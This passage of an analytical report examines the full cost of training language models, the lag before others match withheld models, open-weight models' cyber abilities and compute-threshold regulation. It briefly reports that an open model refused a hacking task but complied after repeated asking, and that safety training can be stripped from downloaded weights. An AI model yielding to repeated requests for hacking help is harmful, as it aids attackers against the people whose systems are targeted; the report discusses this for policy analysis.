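The first two rows cover the work of producing the base models and total $19.7 million, nearly five times the $4.0 million for the final runs. The second row is mostly data preparation. The team spent about 2.4 million GPU-hours, or $7.3 million, deciding what data to train the models on in a short stage after the main run.

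Development used a smaller share of the compute for the institute's earlier models. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports 813 development runs, which used 680,000 of 1.65 million GPU-hours, or 41%. The 2026 paper rounds that share up to about 50% and attributes the increase since then to extra training stages, each with its own settings to test.

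The GPU-hours reported for final runs already include time lost to faults, which the cost formula leaves out. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that each GPU processed 1,960 tokens a second while training the 32-billion-parameter model, at about 41% utilisation. At that speed, 5.5 trillion tokens should take about 780,000 GPU-hours. The run took 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and 35 days on 1,024, or about 977,000 GPU-hours, because of crashes and other engineering problems. That is 25% more than the formula predicts. Morrison and colleagues give 1.05 million hours for the same run, 35% above the formula's figure. The smaller model needed only about 10% more hours than its measured speed implies.

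Testing also uses machine time. After pretraining, the team trained two copies of the larger model on 100 billion tokens each, merged them and evaluated the results, all in about 36 hours. Training took about 28 of those hours, so merging and testing took roughly a fifth of that time.

*LinMix* (2026), a paper on choosing mixtures of training text, gives a comparable breakdown for a much smaller project. Its reported experiments used about 34,000 GPU-hours, about 7% of them for testing. Preliminary work and failed jobs brought the total to an estimated 51,000 GPU-hours, about 50% more.

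### People, storage and idle machines

Olmo 3 has 30 core contributors and 37 other authors. If each core contributor worked on it for a year at an assumed $300,000, including overheads, their time would have cost $9 million, twice as much as all the final runs. The true figure could easily be half or double that, but it is unlikely to be small compared with the cost of computing.

Storage is cheap by comparison. The team published a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens, which would fill about 34 terabytes at GPT-2's ratio of text to tokens. At an assumed $20 per terabyte, storing it costs about $700 a month. A thousand saved copies of the larger model in mid-training would cost perhaps $8,000 a month. A less visible expense is that the GPUs sit idle while each copy is saved. Morrison, Na and colleagues saw power use fall from over 600 watts per GPU to just over 100 during each save.

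Reserving machines can cost far more than the training run. In March 2026, a typical one-year contract cost $2.35 per GPU-hour, or $21 million for 1,024 H100s. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model would use 12% of those hours, worth about $2.5 million. The institute's full 8.34 million GPU-hours would use 93%. A team doing its own research can therefore keep a reserved cluster busy, but a team copying the work with a single run must find a shorter contract, sublet the machines or pay for months of idle time.

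Ettinger and colleagues estimate the model's cost at $2.75 million by charging $2 per GPU-hour for 1,024 GPUs over the 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the first tuned reasoning model. That figure includes waiting, testing and several attempts at tuning, but not developing the recipe on smaller models.

### How much of a company's research budget goes on final runs

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Figures for OpenAI come from press reports about documents it showed investors.

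| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The OpenAI total depends on an accounting assumption. The documents showed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, a cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research computing. Counting $1 billion or $3 billion instead would change the share to about 12% or 8%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

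MiniMax's final-run share is less certain. About 40% of its estimated final-run spending went on Hailuo 02, a video model whose compute Denain and Wu had to guess. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, but that is too low because the research budget still includes video work.

The companies' budgets also pay for basic research, synthetic data and models they never released, so the shares don't mean that a single model costs ten times its final run. For Olmo 3, where nearly all the spending went to one family of models, the full computing bill was 5.6 times the cost of the final runs.

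### DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million

The best-known final-run cost comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 NVIDIA H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
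|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer passages | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Tuning | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours are plausible. At six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the chips would have had to run at 35% of their rated 16-bit speed. That is not a demanding rate, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which run faster. Epoch AI also estimates that pretraining cost $5.3 million, but it used DeepSeek's own throughput and token count, so its estimate isn't independent evidence. At $3 per GPU-hour, the total would be $8.4 million.

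DeepSeek said its figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries, and it is based on rental prices for the chips, although DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. Tuning took only 5,000 GPU hours partly because the model learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek's R1 models, whose cost isn't in the table.

The caveat got lost in January 2025, when many in the industry and on Wall Street fixed on the figure of $6 million, as CNBC's *DeepSeek’s hardware spend could be as high as $500 million* (2025) recounts. Technology shares fell, and Nvidia and Broadcom lost a combined $800 billion of market value in one day. Much of the excitement was about R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, and Epoch AI found that people often confused the pretraining of V3 with the reinforcement learning that produced R1.

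Researchers have made the same mistake. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares $5–6 million for DeepSeek-V3 with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a ratio of nearly 20, without mentioning what the smaller figure excludes. Comparing the compute used in the two final training runs is fairer. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o used between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 to 15 times as much as V3.

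In *DeepSeek Debates*, written for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate DeepSeek's wider spending. They call the $6 million figure wrong, which is unfair to DeepSeek, since the figure is about right for what it is meant to measure. More importantly, they argue that inventing the methods cost far more than using them once. Multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text, took a team several months to develop. The estimates below range over a factor of several hundred because they measure different things.

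| What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| V3's official run | $5.576 million |
| V3 with experiments, if final runs took the same share as at Olmo 3 | About $31 million |
| V3 with experiments, using the shares at MiniMax and OpenAI | $25–58 million |
| DeepSeek's spending on GPUs up to January 2025 | Over $500 million |
| DeepSeek's servers, excluding about $944 million to operate them | About $1.6 billion |

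The middle rows use other organisations' ratios, so they give only a rough idea of scale. The last two rows are outside estimates that DeepSeek hasn't confirmed. They also cover machines that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, share for trading, research and serving models. Attributing the full cost of those machines to V3 would be as misleading as leaving out the experiments. Patel and colleagues also estimate a staff of about 150, with reported offers above $1.3 million for promising candidates. Even at $300,000 each, a year's salaries would total $45 million, eight times the cost of the official run.

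### Text that a stronger model wrote or chose

A cheap run may also benefit from a teacher, a stronger model that wrote, rephrased or graded some of the training text. The run's price doesn't include the cost of training the teacher, which the teacher's developer paid.

The published costs of several of the cheapest base models leave out the cost of other models that helped select or write their training data. To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 70B grade a sample of web pages for educational value, then trained a small program to apply similar grades to the rest. The best DataComp-LM filter learned to recognize good text partly from answers written by GPT-4. NVIDIA's ClimbMix draws on collections in which models rewrote web pages or composed new text. Training Llama 3 70B cost about $19 million at $3 per GPU-hour, while a nanochat run costs tens of dollars.

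The benefit of using an existing model to prepare training data is hard to isolate because the datasets differ in other ways too. Nanochat's switch from FineWeb-Edu to ClimbMix cut the cost of a run from about $66 to $48. If rewriting were the only difference between the two datasets, a developer without it would pay about 37% more. Grading may save more. If a developer lost the whole of the roughly fourfold gap between the best and worst DataComp-LM filters, matching GPT-3's MMLU score would cost about $96,000 instead of $24,000. That is an upper limit, because a filter can also learn from text that people wrote. MPT-30B matched GPT-3 without a teacher model. MosaicML trained it mainly on ordinary web pages, code and papers, at a cost of about $398,000.

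Tuned models rely on teacher models much more heavily than base models do. For Olmo 3, the institute used another 4.9 million hours on AMD chips at the Frontier supercomputer to generate and select tuning data. The 8.34 million H100-hours don't include these hours, and the two figures aren't comparable because the AMD chips are slower. But generating the data emitted slightly more carbon than all the final training runs, 675 tonnes against 647.

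If a developer keeps its model's weights private but sells access to the model, others can still train on its output. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with its Claude models. Patel and colleagues believe that DeepSeek trained partly on output from OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid. If a developer blocked such access completely, imitators would still have the datasets already published and the open models that helped make them, but no output from the newer model.

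### Barriers that a dollar total hides

A price in GPU-hours leaves out how many machines a run needs to finish in a reasonable time. A few rented machines are enough only for small models. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) trained a model of about a billion parameters on 210 billion tokens in 15 days with a single eight-GPU machine. Much larger runs would take years on the same equipment.

| Run | GPU-hours | Time on one eight-GPU machine | Linked chips | Time on those chips |
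|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-billion-parameter model | 2,880 | 15 days | 8 | 15 days |
| MosaicML's 2022 recipe for GPT-3 | 77,000 | 13 months | 256 | 13 days |
| Olmo 3 32B, pretraining | 1.05 million | 15 years | 512, then 1,024 | 45 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.79 million | 40 years | 2,048 | 57 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 440 years | 16,000 | 80 days |

The row for MosaicML's recipe is a calculation at 40% utilisation, and the last two rows assume that the chips ran without a break.

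The chips in a large run have to exchange results at every training step, so they need fast connections, and a thousand GPUs scattered across several providers would not work. For one of the institute's first models with 7 billion parameters, *OLMo* (2024) lists 27 machines with eight A100s each, connected at 800 gigabits a second. Cloud companies commonly limit how many GPUs a new customer can rent, and large linked clusters usually require a negotiated contract, so a developer with enough money for a run may still be unable to get the hardware.

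Export rules add a barrier for developers in some countries. NVIDIA designed the H800 to comply with American limits on sales to China. By January 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, Chinese developers could buy only the H20, another modified chip. DeepSeek got around the limits partly because High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any restrictions, and later acquired H800s while the rules still allowed them. A Chinese newcomer with the same budget could not have legally bought the same cluster in 2025.

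Using the chips well takes skill. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that moves data between chips while they are still calculating, which made up for much of the speed lost to the H800's slower connections. They also reported no loss spikes serious enough to make them repeat training, a problem that had raised K2's costs. Unmodified standard software can be slow even at small scale. In *LinMix*, training a billion-parameter model on 32 billion tokens with default code took 233 GPU-hours. On a chip as fast as the H100, 40% utilisation would have cut that to about 135.

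### What an imitator can skip

Much of the spending on experiments produces knowledge that others can reuse cheaply once someone publishes it. In the NanoGPT speedrun, an extreme case, contestants put in about $250,000 of labour by METR's estimate, and anyone can now repeat the result for about 52 cents.

A similar estimate is possible for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. An imitator could download the training text, code and settings and repeat only the final base-model stages, which took 1.10 million H100-hours, or $3.3 million at $3 an hour. Adding 50% for tests and failed jobs, the proportion *LinMix* reports, gives about $5 million. The institute's own bill for the base models was $19.7 million, although that also covered the smaller one. *Train Once, Answer All* has already reused the code, settings and training data that the institute had published for an earlier model, and it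 also saved development compute by fitting several experiments into one run.

Denain and Wu looked for the same effect among companies. Those that follow the leaders should need fewer experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of their budgets. MiniMax fits that pattern and Z.ai doesn't, but the comparison covers only three companies and has wide error margins, so it can't settle the matter. It is also a weak test of the cheapest kind of imitation, which is repeating a published recipe, because both companies were trying to build competitive products, and that takes experiments too.

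How much a team saves by copying an earlier training run depends on how much the original developer disclosed and how closely the new run matches the old one. Ettinger and colleagues developed their recipe on models with at most 7 billion parameters, then applied it at 32 billion. A team that used it for a model with several hundred billion parameters would be relying on settings nobody had tested at that size, and a failed run would cost tens of millions of dollars.

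## How long can withholding weights keep a capability scarce?

When a developer keeps a model's weights private, others who want the same capability have to pay for their own training run, and the price of that run falls every year. Those with smaller budgets have to wait until they can afford it. If the price falls 2.5-fold a year, someone with a hundredth of the original cost to spend will wait about five years. Organisations with budgets close to the original developer's don't have to wait for the price to fall. DeepMind, for example, had a better model than GPT-3 within seven months. In the first months of 2026, the best models with public weights were only about four months behind the best private ones.

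### The shelf-life formula

Suppose a training run costs C today and its price falls by a factor of r every year. After t years it costs C ÷ rᵗ. A developer with a budget of B can afford it once that price has fallen to B, and solving for t gives

shelf life in years = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(r)

For a budget 100 times smaller than the cost, the numerator is ln(100), or 4.61. The denominator is 0.47 if the price falls 1.6-fold a year, 0.92 if it falls 2.5-fold and 2.30 if it falls 10-fold.

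| Cost ÷ budget | 1.6-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 years | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| 100 | 9.8 years | 5.0 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 14.7 years | 7.5 years | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 19.6 years | 10.1 years | 4 years |

The middle column uses the best-supported rate for base models, and the outer two fall within the range of published estimates. Each shelf life in the left column is almost five times as long as the corresponding one in the right column.

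Errors in the cost estimate matter much less, because the formula takes the logarithm of the cost. If costs fall 2.5-fold a year and the true cost is twice the published figure, the shelf life grows by only nine months. If experiments and failed runs make the true cost five times the published figure, it grows by 1.8 years.

The formula assumes the imitator's budget stays the same. If the budget grows by a factor of g each year, the denominator becomes ln(r) + ln(g). Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. An imitator whose budget grew that fast would close a hundredfold gap in 2.6 years instead of five. A well-funded startup might manage such growth for a while, but a hobbyist or university laboratory could not.

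The budget used therefore has to be that of the actor one is worried about. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $210 million at $3 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation. The table includes a rate of 2.1-fold, the more cautious one for large models.

| Budget | 1.6-fold a year | 2.1-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.6 years | 1 year | 0.8 years |
| $10 million | 6.5 years | 4.1 years | 3.3 years |
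| $1 million | 11 years | 7.2 years | 5.8 years |
| $10,000 | 21 years | 13 years | 11 years |

The longest entries assume that chips and methods will keep improving at the same pace for a decade or two. Nobody can know that, so these entries support only the rough claim that a lone individual would have to wait a long time.

### Who matched GPT-2, GPT-3 and Llama, and when

OpenAI released only the smallest version of GPT-2 when it announced the model in February 2019. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the staged release gave the company time to study the risks and benefits of each size before releasing the next.

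Other groups replicated GPT-2 before the nine months were over. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, although none had made a full-size model public. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy in *OpenGPT-2* before OpenAI released its own full-size model. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling had done the work. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt the training text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

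The students put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google donated. An undergraduate in Munich used the same Google programme to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, according to *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, and planned to release it on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to. OpenAI's statement in August implies that the student did not release it. For a developer with donated chips, money was no barrier, and withholding the weights kept the capability scarce only for as long as it took to collect the text and train the model.

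GPT-3 stayed scarce for longer. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, traces the spread of similar models after GPT-3's publication in May 2020. DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, within seven months but kept it private. The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 itself was Meta's OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3's publication. Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers. In July 2022, after 26 months, a large research collaboration that included Hugging Face released BLOOM, a model of similar size that anyone could download.

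Cottier looked for every model comparable to GPT-3 up to September 2022 and found 13. He was 85% confident that no university, very small company or independent group had replicated GPT-3 on its own. EleutherAI, an independent group that had set out to replicate it, had reached 20 billion parameters. Cottier concluded that the cost of computing was the main barrier.

Keeping the weights private did not hide the result, though. Cottier thinks DeepMind moved fastest because it already understood how capable larger models could be, whereas Google, which had given this less attention, took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3. He also thinks excitement over OpenAI's paid access to GPT-3 encouraged others to build their own models.

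The table compares the actual waits with the formula's prediction at 2.5-fold a year.

| Model matched | Matching model | Actual wait | Cost of the match | Predicted wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenGPT-2 | 6–9 months | $50,000 | None |
| GPT-2 (CORE score) | nanochat | 7 years | $73 | 7 years |
| GPT-3 | Gopher | 7 months | 1.6 times GPT-3's compute | None |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B | 1.9 years | $1.7 million | 2.1 years |
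| GPT-3 | MPT-30B | 3.1 years | $900,000 | 1.9 years |
| GPT-3 (MMLU score) | DataComp-LM | 4 years | $32,000 | 5.6 years |
| Llama 2 7B (MMLU score) | DataComp-LM, short run | 1 year | $22,000 | 2.5 years |

The nanochat row agrees exactly because the 2.5-fold rate was calculated from that run. The OPT-175B row uses Cottier's estimates for both models, including $12 million for GPT-3, because he costed the two runs in the same way. Elsewhere the formula is off by up to a year and a half in either direction. The Llama row is weak evidence about secrecy because Meta had already published the weights, so few people needed to reproduce the model.

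The formula works reasonably well for actors who have to wait for a lower price. For those who can already pay, it predicts no delay, but they actually take six to nine months to notice the result, decide to copy it and do the work. Well-funded imitators matched GPT-2 more than six years before anyone could train an equivalent model for under $100.

### Why the leaders stay ahead

Falling costs help the leaders as well as their imitators. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model in which money buys compute and compute buys performance:

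compute = f_h(money)

performance = f_a(compute) = f_a(f_h(money))

Here f_h is the amount of computing a dollar buys, and f_a is the model performance a given amount of computing yields. Better chips raise f_h and better methods raise f_a. As a result, the same performance costs less each year (the access effect), and the same money buys better performance (the performance effect).

They trace the two effects through three groups. Large investors spend heavily to build the most capable models, secondary actors such as mid-sized companies spend moderately, and individuals and academics have little to spend. Suppose a dangerous capability X appears once a model's performance passes a certain level. As efficiency improves, the large investors reach that level first, then the secondary actors and finally the individuals. By the time individuals can train a model with capability X, the large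 investors' models perform well above that level.

If the cost of training a given model falls 2.5-fold a year, an actor with a hundredth of the leader's budget can train today's leading model in five years. If both budgets stay fixed, the leader can by then train a model with about 100 times the effective compute of today's, so the gap in effective compute is still about 100-fold. If the leader's spending instead grows 2.4-fold a year, the gap after five years is about 8,000-fold. Each new generation of leading models then costs more than the last and takes longer to come within a fixed budget, so an imitator with such a budget would cover only about six months of the frontier's progress in each calendar year.

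Pilz and colleagues first assume constant budgets, equal access to new methods, and actors who can use only the models they train themselves, then relax these assumptions. In practice, large investors raise their budgets and keep more of their methods secret than they used to. OpenAI published the design and training details of GPT-2 but almost none for GPT-4. Both changes extend the leaders' advantage. Relaxing the third assumption reduces that advantage, because a developer can publish its model's weights or a thief can steal them.

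The leaders' advantage also shrinks if extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one is barely more useful, and followers catch up. Most language tasks seem far from the point where improvement stops mattering, but a particular dangerous task could have such a point. Once a model can design a working pathogen, a more capable model may add little to the harm.

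Narrow scientific models are another exception. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. That is about $210 of computing at $3 per H100-hour, so withholding such a model's weights can't make retraining unaffordable. Any remaining scarcity comes from the training data and the skill needed to use it.

### What the lead time is for

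Pilz and colleagues argue that the time society has to prepare for a dangerous capability is the period between its discovery by leading developers and its spread. Developers could test their models for dangerous abilities and tell governments what they find. Governments could tighten checks on laboratory equipment and orders for synthetic DNA, so that knowledge from a model is harder to turn into a weapon. Companies with stronger models could use them to find and fix software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them.

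All of this depends on the developer noticing the capability. Pilz and colleagues warn that some abilities may be discovered only after many people have used a model, which uses up part of the lead before anyone starts to prepare.

The value of a lead also depends on how the harm arises. In cybersecurity, much of the danger comes from the gap between attackers and defenders, so a defender with a better model can remain safe as older capabilities spread. In biology, an attacker may need only a fixed level of ability. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. In such cases, defenders' better models don't remove the threat, so other defences need to be ready before the capability spreads.

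Withholding the weights of a model that nobody can reliably control doesn't help if someone else eventually trains an equivalent. A joint pause by developers works only while few organisations can build such a model, and that number gradually grows as training costs fall.

### What an imitator's base model lacks

The shelf-life formula covers only the cost of a base model, but most of the abilities that worry people belong to finished systems. A developer who has trained an equivalent base model still has to tune it, usually with a lot of reinforcement learning, and connect it to tools such as a web browser or command line.

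Epoch AI's data suggest how much the work after pretraining can add. On its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, DeepSeek's R1 model of May 2025 scored 142.2. The company's V3.2 model of December 2025 scored 146.5 with only about 5% more training compute (4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP against 4.0 × 10²⁴). The uncertainty ranges overlap, and V3.2 may have gained from other changes, but if the difference is real, the extra compute can't explain much of it. An imitator who repeated only the pretraining would miss such gains.

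According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, this index and a similar one from CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, measure coding ability with a simple command line and a fixed token budget. Developers train their models to work inside richer programs such as Claude Code, so two models with equal scores could differ in ordinary use, and either could be better.

Keeping the tuning methods and tools private should keep a capability scarce for longer than the pretraining price implies. But imitators can copy the tuning more cheaply by training on the finished model's answers. The balance between these effects probably varies by capability. Skills visible in a model's answers, such as solving a maths problem step by step, should be easier to copy than the ability to carry out a week-long task with private tools.

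### Other developers' open weights

If another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, anyone can download them, including actors who can't afford to train a model themselves. Withholding the original weights then no longer keeps the capability scarce.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on its index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier put the average lag at three months.

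On cybersecurity the lag is somewhat longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks that take many steps to break into. The best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. Open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind.

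AISI regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it didn't try to get the best performance from the open models. It also cautions that the result doesn't predict whether open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months on its cyber index, where Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was the leading open model. The two organisations use different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap has widened since July.

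These lags are far too short for falling pretraining prices to explain. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, or about $12 million at $3 per H100-hour. Released in January 2026, it scored 148.2, against 150.0 for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 11 times as much compute, though it labels that number speculative. If prices fall 2.5-fold a year, a developer spending an eleventh as much should need about 2.6 years to catch up, but Moonshot had almost done so in under six months.

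Some of the difference may come from how far each company relied on tuning, and some from what Moonshot learned from others' published methods or models' answers. Epoch AI says such efficiency is the main way companies with less compute can compete, though they have fewer chips for experiments and for serving users. Whatever the cause, an open-weight developer with tens of millions of dollars can make a comparable model available to everyone, including people with no budget.

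Using a downloaded model is cheap. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt at one of its simulated attacks costs about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. If no company will host the model for this purpose, the attacker also has to rent or own suitable machines, but that takes far less money and skill than pretraining.

Leaks can end scarcity even sooner. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that someone leaked the weights 12 days later, during the staged release. A capability therefore stays scarce only until someone leaks the weights, someone else publishes an equivalent, or retraining becomes affordable.

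### Is the delay worth having?

People who favour withholding can point out that it is the only reversible choice. A developer that keeps the weights can monitor how customers use a model, ban abusers, repair its safeguards and withdraw it altogether. AISI stresses that publishing the weights gives up these options permanently. Users can also remove much of the safety training from a downloaded model. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but complied after being asked again a few times. Withholding therefore mostly limits unsupervised use of a capability, since the developer may still sell supervised access to millions of people.

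Withholding weights for even a few months can leave time for useful research. During the staged release of GPT-2, researchers at Cornell University surveyed people on how credible they found its text. Respondents gave the full model 6.91 out of 10 and the version before it 6.72. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate it considered too low to rely on without other evidence.

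When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. That may be because the model was too weak to be much use to criminals, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that the delay prevented harm. OpenAI also acknowledged that motivated actors could replicate language models without a release.

Critics of withholding point out that the best-funded actors, including governments and large companies, had their own versions of withheld models within months, and that some of them may be the actors a developer fears most. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that GPT-2 was so easy to copy that keeping it secret protected nobody, and that defenders needed access to the model to learn how to detect its output. Withholding weights also keeps people from running a model privately, adapting it and studying its inner workings. AISI uses open weights in its own safety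 research.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two policies. If one developer withholds a model while others publish models that are four to seven months behind, it delays everyone's access to the capability by four to seven months. If every developer near the frontier withheld, people with small budgets would have to wait until they could afford to retrain, which would take about seven years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and a budget of $1 million at the cautious rate. The second policy is much more valuable against individuals and small groups, but it needs the cooperation of companies in several countries, some of which publish weights because they are behind. Even this policy gives little protection against an actor with $100 million.

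It is still worthwhile for a single developer to withhold weights when defenders have a specific job to do in those months, such as fixing software the new model can break into. Withholding helps much less against a danger that will take years to prepare for.

### What falling costs do to fixed compute thresholds

Some rules identify the most capable models by the compute used to train them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Pilz and colleagues, GPT-4 was the first model to pass that threshold. A fixed number is easy to apply because developers know roughly how much compute a model will need before training starts, when they can't yet test its abilities.

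A fixed threshold keeps its meaning in operations but not in ability. If better methods cut the compute needed for a capability by a factor of a each year, a capability that first needed F operations drops below a threshold of T after

years = ln(F ÷ T) ÷ ln(a)

The shelf-life formula also applies to a compute threshold, with operations in place of dollars. Cheaper chips don't affect the result, because they lower the price of an operation and not the number needed. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. With a threshold of 10²⁵, a model of equal ability would escape the rule after 1.6 years if the operations needed fell 1.6-fold a year, and after about nine months if they fell 2.8-fold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated.

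Developers have since gone well past that point. Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher on Epoch AI's index than the first GPT-4 with just over a quarter of the compute, which was below 10²⁵ operations. Part of that gain comes from tuning and from reasoning at length before answering, neither of which adds much to pretraining compute. xAI's Grok 4 scored almost the same as Kimi K2.5 but used, by a speculative estimate, 86 times as much compute. Compute predicts ability much better among models trained in the same year than across several years.

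Cheaper chips cause a different problem by letting more developers train models above the rule's compute threshold. A 10²⁵ FLOP training run costs about $21 million at $3 per H100-hour. If chip speed per dollar keeps improving 1.3-fold a year, the same run will cost less than $6 million in five years. The rule would then cover many models that are far from the frontier, while missing smaller models with the abilities that worried regulators when they wrote it.

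Regulators could lower the threshold each year to keep up with a particular capability. A threshold of 10²⁵ that fell 2.8-fold a year would reach about 4.6 × 10²³ after three years. That is less than Meta used to train the largest of its first Llama models, so the rule would apply to many harmless training runs costing around $1 million. Raising the threshold as leading companies spend more would keep the number of regulated companies small, but the rule would not follow older capabilities as they spread.

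Pilz and colleagues accept the second course, at least for a time, because they expect the most severe risks to appear first in the most capable models. They propose that governments monitor the largest computing clusters, that cloud companies check who their biggest customers are, and that society prepare for the capabilities that spread later. The EU's law is somewhat flexible, since the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold if its abilities justify it.

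Overseeing large clusters becomes less effective at controlling a capability as the training run needed to produce it shrinks. Matching GPT-2 now takes under two hours on a single rented machine, and no cloud company would have reason to notice such a run.
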